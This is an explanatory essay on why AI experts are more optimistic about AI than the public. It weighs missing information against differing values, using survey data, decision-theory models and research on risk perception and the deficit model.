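# Do experts and the public disagree about AI because of missing information or different values?

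## The gap between experts and the public, and what could cause it

Surveys in the United States and Britain have found that people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect much more good from it than the general public does. One possible explanation is that the public lacks information and would roughly agree with experts if they knew what experts know. Another is that people understand well enough what is coming but like it less, because they may care about different things or have more to lose.

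Missing information and different values probably both contribute to the gap, and how much each contributes matters for policy. If the gap is mostly missing information, explaining AI better should narrow it, and there is a fair case for giving experts' judgement extra weight in the meantime. If it is mostly a difference in values, explanation will do little, and a machine-learning researcher is no better placed than anyone else to judge how bad it is to lose a job to a machine.

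### The size of the gap

The broadest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. In the second half of 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About three-quarters of experts (76%) thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. About half the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts.

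A third of the public did not know whether AI would help or harm them personally, compared with only 9% of experts. Some of the gap on that question therefore reflects greater uncertainty among the public rather than opposing views.

On particular topics the picture is more mixed, as these further answers from the same two surveys show:

| Share who ... | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
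| are highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| are highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
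| have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The most striking agreement is on regulation. Among both experts and the public, a majority (56% of experts and about six in ten adults) worry more that government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far. So a person can expect AI to benefit the country and still fear that the rules will be too lax. Ignorance of AI is also a poor explanation for the public's wish for tighter rules, since most experts share that worry.

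The public's views have hardly changed since 2024. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys that recruit people at random, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and left out polls that anyone can sign up to. All five found more negative than positive views. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost the same as in 2024. Opinion had soured before then. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

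The size of the minority who view AI positively depends heavily on how the question is worded. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% chose it. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% said more good, nearly four times the share of excited people in Pew's survey. The measured size of the gap between experts and the public therefore depends partly on the questionnaire, though its direction stays the same.

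### Who counts as an expert

Here, an expert is someone with research or professional expertise in AI, and the public means adults sampled to represent a country's whole population, including people who never use AI. This definition of the public is fairly standard, but the groups counted as experts differ considerably from one study to the next.

McClain and colleagues compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, found email addresses for those living in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work or research concerned AI. The conferences covered policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering, so the experts include more than the people who build AI systems. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the answers to match it, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

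The mix of men and women in the expert sample affects the result, because 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure would have been about 50%. That is still nearly three times the public's figure, so the mix cannot explain much of the gap.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second large survey of experts. In the summer of 2024, the team wrote to nearly 100,000 researchers who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, where papers appear before journals publish them. They analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries, mostly from people in universities, and compared them with 2023 surveys of the British public, a rough match at best. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, against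 28% of the public. But when both groups picked possible harms from a list, their top three were the same: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The large difference was over benefits, with 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of the researchers saying they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

Bao, Calice and Brossard found something similar in a 2025 study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits (41% against 21%). This suggests that the typical optimistic expert recognises the dangers of AI but also sees substantial benefits.

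Newer surveys of experts exist, but they are narrower. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These staff are unusual experts because they work close to the newest systems and depend on the company for their living. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025, recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and similar channels. The sample is too small and self-selected to measure the gap, but some of the answers help to explain it.

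The 2024 data still seem to be the latest from a broad sample of experts. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, charts expert and public views with figures that match Pew's, including the 64% of adults who expect fewer jobs. Expert opinion may well have shifted in two years of fast progress.

### Two kinds of disagreement

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, a distinction that fits this case well (*Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible views about what is or will be true, as when one thinks AI will raise unemployment and the other thinks it won't. They disagree in attitude when one favors something and the other opposes it, so that they can't both have what they want.

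Most moral disputes involve disagreement about both facts and attitudes, according to Oxford University Press's short summary of Stevenson's argument, but attitudes dominate. They determine which facts are relevant, and the dispute ends only when they stop conflicting. Science can usually settle the factual part, which may bring the attitudes together, but two people may also agree completely about the facts and remain opposed. Stevenson's interest was partly practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that if people understood what kind of problem they had, they might also see which methods could resolve it.

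A simple model from decision theory makes the distinction easier to work with. Suppose a person's support for a policy is the sum, over everything the policy might lead to, of how likely the person thinks each outcome is times how good or bad the person holds it to be:

$$S_i = \sum_k p_{ik}\, v_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to outcome $k$, and $v_{ik}$ is the value of that outcome to that person, negative if it is bad. The person supports the policy when the total is above zero. Two people disagree in belief when their $p$'s differ, and a difference in their $v$'s is one possible cause of disagreement in attitude.

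Take a government that wants an AI system to decide claims for disability benefit. Say there are two outcomes to consider. Claimants might get decisions in days instead of months, and some might get wrongful refusals that no official will reverse. An engineer who favours the system and two citizens who oppose it, Ruth and Tom, all think quick decisions 90% likely and value them at +10, which contributes +9 to each total. They differ only over the refusals:

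| | Probability of wrongful refusals | Value of wrongful refusals | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10% | −20 | −2 | +7 |
| Ruth | 60% | −20 | −12 | −3 |
| Tom | 10% | −120 | −12 | −3 |

Ruth has the same values as the engineer but thinks the harm is six times as likely. Tom accepts the engineer's probability but gives wrongful refusals six times as much weight, perhaps because he thinks a state should almost never wrongly refuse a disabled person.

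A pollster who asks whether they support the system gets the same answer from both, and so does one who asks how strongly they feel, because both totals are −3. Even a pollster who learned that the refusals contributed −12 could not work out the percentage and the value behind that number, because many pairs multiply to −12, such as 60% times −20, 10% times −120, or 1% times −1,200.

Suppose a trustworthy audit finds that the chance of wrongful refusals is 10%. Ruth's total rises to +7 and she becomes a supporter, while Tom already believed this and remains opposed. Evidence could still change Tom's mind, but only by showing that the probability is below 7.5%, whereas Ruth needs it only to be below 45%. This is one way to understand Stevenson's point that attitudes determine which facts matter.

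The model leaves out people who object to a use of AI whatever its consequences, because no finite weight describes them well. In a Pew survey that the podcast host Robert Wiblin discussed in 2025 with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about faith in God. It seems unlikely that many of them estimated the chance of bad advice before answering.

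Real poll questions have the same ambiguity as the invented one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair, but the result doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Given the stakes, someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both reasonably say "very concerned".

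Questions about what will happen come closer to measuring belief alone. In McClain and colleagues' data, 33% of the public expects fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, and the two groups roughly agree about cashiers. Yet the public is more than twice as likely as experts to be highly concerned about job loss overall. The public does expect more job losses in total, which can explain some of this difference in concern, but probably not all of it.

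### Where the disagreement could come from

Experts and the public disagree about what AI can do. In Pew's survey, 51% of experts thought AI would already do a better job than professional drivers at driving people around, compared with 19% of the public. Over half of the Anthropic staff surveyed by Sacher and colleagues think that by 2030 AI could take over at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. These are factual disagreements that time will settle. But expecting more of AI can go with pessimism about its effects. In both groups that Sacher and colleagues surveyed, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

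Hardly anyone can check a forecast about AI first-hand, so most people's estimates depend on whom they trust. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. A citizen who discounts a developer's promises for that reason disbelieves the information rather than lacks it. General distrust of the industry seems a weak explanation for the gap, though, because experts have nearly as little confidence in AI companies as the public does. Pew's questions about confidence did not cover whom people believe about AI, which is more relevant.

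People's values can differ in how bad they consider a given outcome and in which outcomes they think of at all. Yam said the public's main fears are the erosion of human abilities and the loss of control. Wiblin, who considers himself an insider, replied that he more or less shared the worries about people's capabilities and relationships but would not put them at the top of his list. This is similar to Tom's disagreement with the engineer, but one conversation is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

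Stakes are easy to confuse with values. A stake is what a person stands to gain or lose, and it can differ even between people with the same beliefs and values. A truck driver and a software researcher may think self-driving trucks are equally likely and care equally about unemployment, but only the driver is likely to lose a job to them. The model includes both stakes and values in $v$, so separating them requires further questions.

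Surveys about training AI models on copyrighted work show how hard it is to measure the effect of having a stake in AI. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners favoured training on such material without the owners' consent, against 4% of the public. They point to a possible conflict of interest, since AI jobs pay well and easier access to data speeds up careers. If that were the main cause, one would expect people in companies to be much more permissive than people in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found almost no difference, with 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics wanting companies to get explicit permission. In the British poll they used for comparison, 37% of the public wanted the same, though a quarter answered "don't know". The two studies therefore disagree on whether experts or the public are more protective of creators, and their samples and wordings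 are so different that it is hard to say which to believe.

Finally, the two groups may use words differently. McClain and colleagues asked experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, and 79% said almost constantly or several times a day, while 27% of the public said this of themselves. Some of the difference may be because people do not know that AI chooses what they see on social media. Some may be because the public uses "AI" to mean chatbots, while experts use it to mean any machine-learning system.

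Creativity is a clearer case. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners strongly believed that AI models cannot be creative. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any production of new ideas as creative, including new combinations of old ones, while people tend to hold art to a stricter standard that requires intention and meaning. If so, two people could agree on everything a model does and care about the same things, but still give opposite answers. Defining creativity in the question might remove that disagreement without changing anyone's mind about AI.

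## The case that the public lacks information

If experts and the public want much the same things from AI, such as better medicine, safe roads, secure incomes and decisions that people can appeal, then they must disagree because they expect different things to happen. In that case, the public would probably move towards the experts if it knew what they know. On this view, most sceptics are like Ruth, whom a sound audit would win over.

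This view has a fair amount in its favour. Only a minority of Americans can correctly identify everyday uses of AI. Many people told Pew they were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, and people without a settled opinion are presumably the easiest to persuade with facts. Experts and the public also seem to share many goals, such as wanting more control over AI in their own lives.

### The deficit model

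Researchers who study public attitudes to science call this idea the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes it as the view that people resist new technology because of "ignorance, superstition and fear". According to the model, people who understood the science behind nuclear power or genetics would view them more favourably and come closer to expert opinion. The idea took hold in the 1980s, when surveys showed that Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science, and scientists feared that public suspicion would cost them funding.

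An obvious test is to compare the opinions of people who know a lot with those of people who know little. But well-informed people also tend to be richer and better educated, which may explain any difference in their opinions. Political scientists have a way of adjusting for this.

### Simulating an informed public

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, estimated what Americans would think about policy if they were all equally well informed. He used national election surveys from 1988 and 1992. The method has three steps:

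1. Ask a sample of people for their opinions on policy, record their income, sex, race and so on, and give them a quiz on political facts, such as who the chief justice is.
2. Use regression, a statistical method for fitting an equation to data, to estimate how opinions vary with quiz scores among people of similar backgrounds.
3. Give everyone the top quiz score in the equation, leave their backgrounds as they are, and average the opinions that it predicts.

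In a simple version, with $y_i$ for person $i$'s opinion, $K_i$ for the quiz score and $X_i$ for background, the fitted equation and the simulated opinion are

$$y_i = a + bK_i + cX_i + dK_iX_i + e_i$$

$$y_i^{*} = a + bK_{\max} + cX_i + dK_{\max}X_i$$

The term with $d$ lets the effect of knowledge differ between groups, and $e_i$ is what the equation doesn't explain. The average of $y_i^{*}$ is the public's "enlightened preference".

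Here is an invented example, in which people rate their support for AI in public services from 0 to 10:

| Group | Share of the public | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who know a lot about AI | 30% | 7 |
| Graduates who know little | 10% | 5 |
| Non-graduates who know a lot | 15% | 6 |
| Non-graduates who know little | 45% | 3 |

The public's actual average score on AI in public services is 4.85, which is slightly unfavourable. The simulation moves all graduates to 7 and all non-graduates to 6, which raises the average to 6.4, a clearly favourable score.

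With real data, Althaus found that ignorance made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. He later used a 1996 survey to simulate what people would think if they were fully informed. In the survey, 62% preferred a strong government to the free market for handling economic problems, but in the simulation this fell to 47%. The survey also found 54% against abortion on demand, while the simulation put 56% in favour.

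Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, compared economists with the public, which is closer to the comparison between AI experts and the public. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 people with doctorates in economics answered the same questions. In many of the questions, respondents rated a possible reason why the economy was not doing better as a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The public put much more blame than economists did on foreign aid, on companies sending jobs overseas and on technology displacing workers.

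Economists might disagree with the public because their good incomes and secure jobs lead them to mistake what is good for them for what is good for everyone, or because they share an ideology. Caplan tested both possibilities by adjusting for income, job security, race, sex, age, ideology and party, among other things. He then estimated what the average American would believe with a doctorate in economics and no other change. The estimated beliefs were usually closer to the economists' than to the public's, and on technology and jobs they matched the economists' almost completely. In his fuller account of the work, circumstances and ideology explain at most 20% of the gap between economists and the public, and he attributes the rest to economists' greater knowledge.

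Caplan suspects that the public makes similar errors well beyond economics. In an essay for Cato Unbound, he gave toxicology and cancer as examples. In a piece for the Mercatus Center, he compared economics with mathematics and history, where few people would side with the public against the professionals.

The comparison with mathematics is much weaker for AI, because mathematicians can prove their results, while nobody can yet check a forecast of what AI will do to employment by 2045. Training in machine learning also doesn't cover labour markets. If economists are right that earlier machines made people richer without lasting job losses, that is some evidence against the public's expectation of fewer jobs. But many AI experts also expect fewer jobs, and people disagree partly about whether AI resembles earlier machines.

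### What the simulation assumes

Althaus's and Caplan's estimates both depend on a strong assumption. Once the equation has adjusted for background, people with and without the knowledge must differ in nothing else that affects their opinions. If they do differ, the gap between them has two parts:

$$\bar{y}_{\text{informed}} - \bar{y}_{\text{uninformed}} = \text{effect of knowledge} + \left(\bar{y}^{\,0}_{\text{informed}} - \bar{y}^{\,0}_{\text{uninformed}}\right)$$

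Here $\bar{y}^{\,0}$ is the average opinion that a group would hold without the knowledge. The simulation treats the part in brackets as zero.

Suppose that, in the invented example, many people read about AI because they already like it, and that knowledge adds only one point to anyone's support. Informing the other 55% of the public would then raise the average from 4.85 to only 5.4, not 6.4. The survey answers would be the same in both cases, so a researcher could not use them to determine which average to expect.

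Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, raise a related problem for proposals to restrict voting to knowledgeable citizens. They compare knowledge to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people whose risk was high to begin with. Similarly, knowledge might improve people's judgement, but knowledgeable people might still judge no better than other people on average if whatever led them to acquire the knowledge also made their judgement worse.

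This seems a serious worry about AI experts. Training in AI surely helps people understand what the systems can do. But people who choose the field may have been unusually hopeful about technology before they began training, and they then work among similar people, often in jobs that depend on AI's success. Anthropic's staff, for instance, chose to join a company that builds frontier AI. Adjusting for income and political party would not remove such differences, since almost nobody gets an expert's training without choosing an expert's career.

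Caplan reasonably argues that critics of economists should name the bias they suspect. They usually named self-interest and ideology, but neither explained much of the gap between economists and the public. For AI, an obvious candidate is the enthusiasm that draws people into the field, but some people enter it because they fear what AI might do, so expert opinion could be biased in either direction.

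### How closely attitudes follow knowledge

If ignorance were the main reason for public scepticism, we would expect well-informed people to be clearly more favourable to science than badly informed people. Allum and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. They reanalysed 193 national surveys from 40 countries, from 1989 onwards, and adjusted for age, sex and education.

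Allum and colleagues found a weak link between people's knowledge of science and their attitudes to it. People whose quiz scores were one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average had attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than average. For general science knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. General science knowledge had practically no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food, and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. The link varied little from country to country, and the researchers call it "shallow but broad".

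These results count against the idea that science lessons would make the public much keener on new technology. They are weaker evidence about forecasts, because someone could correctly answer a quiz question such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves with no idea of what a technology will do to society. More relevant knowledge also seems to matter more, since knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to genetically modified food better than general knowledge did. The selection problem affects these figures too, because people were not given knowledge at random.

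Studies of AI itself give mixed results. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several in which people who know more about AI tend to approve of it more. In German research by Said and colleagues, people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. Horowitz and colleagues found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to support self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that graduate students in computing were more positive about AI than the public, though many of these students probably liked computers before they enrolled.

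However, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding as a challenge to the deficit model, and it is one if the model means that knowledge reduces fear.

AI experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. If people learned what experts know, they might worry as much as before, or more, and still view AI more favourably overall. A study that measures only perceived risk would miss this change in attitude.

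### Hearing the experts and not believing them

Some people know what the experts think and reject it. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes the classic case, drawn from interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, northern England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected areas. It said the ban would last about three weeks, then extended it indefinitely. Scientists advised farmers to hold on to their lambs because the contamination would soon fall. Farmers who did so faced extra costs and lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

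The scientists had relied on a model of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, from which plants can keep absorbing caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. The restrictions on Britain's upland areas lasted 26 years, according to Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, they fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the experiment, and the scientists later abandoned it for that reason. Many farmers suspected a conspiracy. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, and the authorities had concealed much about a 1957 reactor fire there. Wynne argues that in cases like this people are mainly judging whether the institutions deserve their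 trust, and that experts mistake their distrust for a failure to understand science.

The farmers' scepticism was reasonable, but they were specialists in hill farming. Few members of the public know anything comparable about AI that researchers have overlooked, except perhaps about their own jobs. Wynne also chose a case in which the experts were badly wrong, so it shows that distrust can be sensible but not how often it is.

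Probability theory shows why a distrustful person can hear a reassurance and hardly change her mind. Let $R$ be an expert's statement that a system is safe. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid R)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(R\mid \text{safe})}{P(R\mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Say Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that the benefits system will produce wrongful refusals, and the engineer tells her it won't. If she thinks he would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, her estimate should fall to 14%, and she will support the system. If she thinks he would say it 80% of the time even when it is false, her estimate should fall only to 57%, and she will stay opposed despite having the same information.

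In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) tested a similar question about economics. They compared a panel of 41 leading economists with a representative sample of Americans on 19 questions, and found that the share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was still 30 points when they compared the economists only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, whose political views were similar to the economists'. The gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with each other, as one would expect if expert knowledge caused it.

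They then told people what the experts thought. In one wave of the survey, three of the questions began with the words "Nearly all economic experts agree that", and Sapienza and Zingales compared the answers with those from a wave without these words:

| Share agreeing that ... | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| a carbon tax is better than emission standards for cars | 23% | 26% |
| the NAFTA trade agreement was good for Americans | 46% | 51% |
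| stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 42% |

The first two changes are small, and with about 1,000 households in each wave, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three or four points. People moved away from the experts on stock prices. Because the answers came from different waves, not random halves of one sample, something else may have changed between waves.

Further questions about the carbon tax help to explain the resistance. Most people (70%) knew that emission standards would make cars more expensive. Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a petrol tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% said yes. When asked why not, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts. So most of the distrust was about whether the government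 would keep its promise, which economists tend to assume without saying so. AI experts may make similar assumptions, for example that the wealth AI creates will reach ordinary people.

But these results do not refute Caplan. Sapienza and Zingales told people that economists agreed but not why, whereas Caplan imagines Americans with years of training. He also doubts that voters merely lack information and thinks they are attached to their mistakes. *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests calling the mistakes "correlated errors" rather than biases if ignorance is the main cause. The distinction matters because people who are merely ignorant should accept a correction more readily than people who like what they believe.

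### Telling ignorance from distrust

A survey could separate ignorance from distrust by asking people what they think AI experts expect, as well as what they expect themselves. The two explanations predict different answers:

| | If people lack information | If people distrust the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before they hear experts' forecasts | Most do not know what experts expect | Many know what experts expect but expect something else |
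| After they hear the forecasts | Their own estimates move towards the experts', especially among the least informed | They can repeat the forecasts, but their own estimates hardly move |
| When the source changes | It makes little difference | Independent sources, or people speaking against their own interests, are more persuasive |

An experiment could remove the selection problem by choosing at random who hears the experts' forecasts. Those who heard them and those who didn't would then be alike on average in everything else, including their earlier enthusiasm for AI. If Caplan is right about the value of training, explaining the experts' reasons should change people's views more than reporting only their conclusions.

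Whether the obstacle is ignorance or distrust, people's support for AI should rise once they share the experts' expectations, as Ruth's does after the audit. If they share those expectations and still oppose the same uses of AI, neither ignorance nor distrust explains their opposition.

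## The case that the public wants different things

The public might also judge AI more harshly than experts do even if both groups expected the same future. In the benefits system example, Tom accepts the engineer's forecast but still opposes the system. Like him, the public may give more weight than experts to fair treatment, control over one's own life, human contact and meaningful work. The public may also be harmed more, because most of the people who lose jobs to AI will not be the people who build it.

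This explanation can hold even if the public knows little about AI. Someone may have no idea how a language model works and still hold a settled view on whether a machine should decide if her mother gets a care allowance. The explanation also doesn't assume that experts are callous. They tend to judge a technology by effects they can count, such as hours saved or deaths, which may leave out some of what people care about.

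### What a death count leaves out

The best-known support for this idea comes from research on older hazards. Starting in the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate activities and technologies, from nuclear power to spray cans, on numerical scales. The scales covered how risky each one was, whether the people at risk had chosen to take that risk, whether they could control it, and how well scientists understood it. This psychometric approach measures perceptions of risk much as psychologists measure personality.

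*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) showed that people's judgments about hazards cluster. People tend to see the hazards they dread as uncontrollable, involuntary, possibly catastrophic and unfair in who bears the risk. A second cluster, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread matters most to lay people. The more they dread a hazard, the riskier they rate it and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

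Experts' risk ratings tracked actual deaths more closely than lay people's did. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes the study people usually cite for this, a 1985 study by Slovic and two colleagues. Three lay groups and 15 experts rated the risk of death from 30 hazards across American society. The correlation between ratings and actual yearly deaths (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups.

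Slovic argued that lay people were tracking real concerns which expected deaths leave out. One way to write the difference is

$$D = \sum_k p_k\, n_k \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_k p_k\, n_k\, w_{ik}$$

Here $D$ is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of each outcome times the number of people it kills, summed over all outcomes. $R_i$ is the risk as person $i$ sees it, with an extra weight $w_{ik}$ that is larger when, for example, the victims had no choice or many die at once. Someone who only counts deaths sets every weight to 1. A rock climber's death then counts the same as the death of a villager who had no say in the reactor next door, and many people would reject that even if they knew the numbers perfectly.

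AI would presumably score high on dread and unfamiliarity. It is new, its makers can't fully explain what it does, and people can't easily opt out when a bank or an employer uses it on them.

### Doubts about the evidence

Later researchers tried the approach on nanotechnology, which works with extremely small particles and structures and was unfamiliar to most people. Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, gave 375 lay people and 46 experts short descriptions of 20 uses of nanotechnology and of three other hazards for comparison, and asked them to rate the risks and benefits on five-point scales. Both groups rated asbestos as the riskiest, but the lay people saw more risk in nanotechnology than the experts did. Among the uses of nanotechnology, the lay people rated sunscreen, ammunition, food packaging and the release of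 medicines as the riskiest, according to Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007).

Experts and lay people seem to have judged risk in a similar way, although their disagreement looks like a difference in values. In both groups, people who felt more dread or trusted government agencies less tended to rate the risks higher. The experts trusted the agencies more. If that produced the gap, the lay people were closer to Wynne's sheep farmers than to Tom. Siegrist and colleagues concluded that public concern would fall if people trusted the agencies more.

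Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. In the more recent studies, the experts differed from the lay people in social background, which itself predicts how risky people find things.

Wright and colleagues add that the 15 experts in the 1985 study can hardly have been experts on everything from mountain climbing to nuclear power. The experts also seem to have taken "risk" to mean the number of deaths, while lay people may have also considered whether the exposure was voluntary. When the researchers asked directly about voluntariness and control, the two groups gave similar answers. The experts may therefore have cared about these things as much as lay people did, but left them out because they thought they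 were only estimating deaths. In that case, the disagreement was partly about the meaning of a word, like the one over whether AI is creative.

The criticism also weakens the view that the public lacks information, because experts may not have better information to give. Wright and colleagues describe a test in which life-insurance underwriters and students estimated how likely various events were to kill people. Both groups' estimates were too high, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', although the underwriters did somewhat better at comparing pairs of events. Wright and colleagues suggest that experts become accurate only with regular feedback, which weather forecasters get and underwriters mostly don't. Anyone predicting AI's effects over 20 years also lacks that feedback.

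This means that a difference in risk ratings is weak evidence of a difference in values. It doesn't cast doubt on the gap over AI itself, which Pew measured with a thousand experts and much plainer questions.

### What people want from AI

Surveys about AI find the concerns that this explanation predicts. In late 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the Public Record, a survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026). Their most common worries were job losses (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). However, these figures include people who were only somewhat worried.

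People's answers about their own work are more revealing. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs. These shares total well over 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents gave both answers. Doubts about AI's competence can't explain why this group didn't want it, unless they thought their own work was unusually hard for a machine. But across the survey's 14 tasks, people were more willing to accept AI where they thought it was more capable, so beliefs about its abilities matter too.

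Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. So people are not hostile to expertise in general. They don't necessarily think the companies are incompetent either. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of the 1,505 US adults Elon University surveyed in May 2026 expected technology companies to be very or extremely effective at helping people adapt to AI. The questions are too different for a strict comparison. Still, a person can consistently think a company is capable and not want it in charge, and that preference would reflect a value rather than a forecast.

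About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less about AI than other people and trusted AI companies more, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. If people wanted oversight mainly because AI was unfamiliar to them, one would expect a lower figure among these heavy users.

Few surveys have compared the values of people who build AI with those of everyone else. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) did so in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the US, 175 AI practitioners and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Respondents read definitions of 12 values and picked the five most important for AI systems. They then read scenarios, such as a bank using AI to screen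 loan applicants, and rated how much particular values mattered in each and which should take priority when two conflicted.

On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the public did, which fits the idea that the public cares more. But practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, according to the summary in *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a later interview study of practitioners. The public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. These priorities are nearly the opposite of what we would expect if ordinary people were defending human dignity against engineers who care only whether the system works.

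Politics may explain part of this, since liberal-leaning respondents favoured fairness more than conservative ones did. Rankings can also depend on what people believe about AI. A person may pick privacy because she thinks AI threatens it most, and an engineer may leave out safety because he thinks his colleagues are already handling it.

### Judging the same outcome

A cleaner test is to describe an outcome and ask people to judge it, assuming it happens. This fixes the probabilities $p$ in the model of support, so any remaining difference must come from the values $v$.

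*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025), reports an experiment of this kind with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The researchers describe the design in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Coming AI Backlash*. In November 2023 they wrote 81 scenarios in which a company's change affected prices and jobs. In one, smartphones became 50% cheaper, a quarter of factory jobs disappeared and data-science jobs grew by a quarter. Each person judged four scenarios, chosen at random. For a random part of the sample, the cause in all four was AI, and for the rest it was offshoring, meaning that the company moved work abroad.

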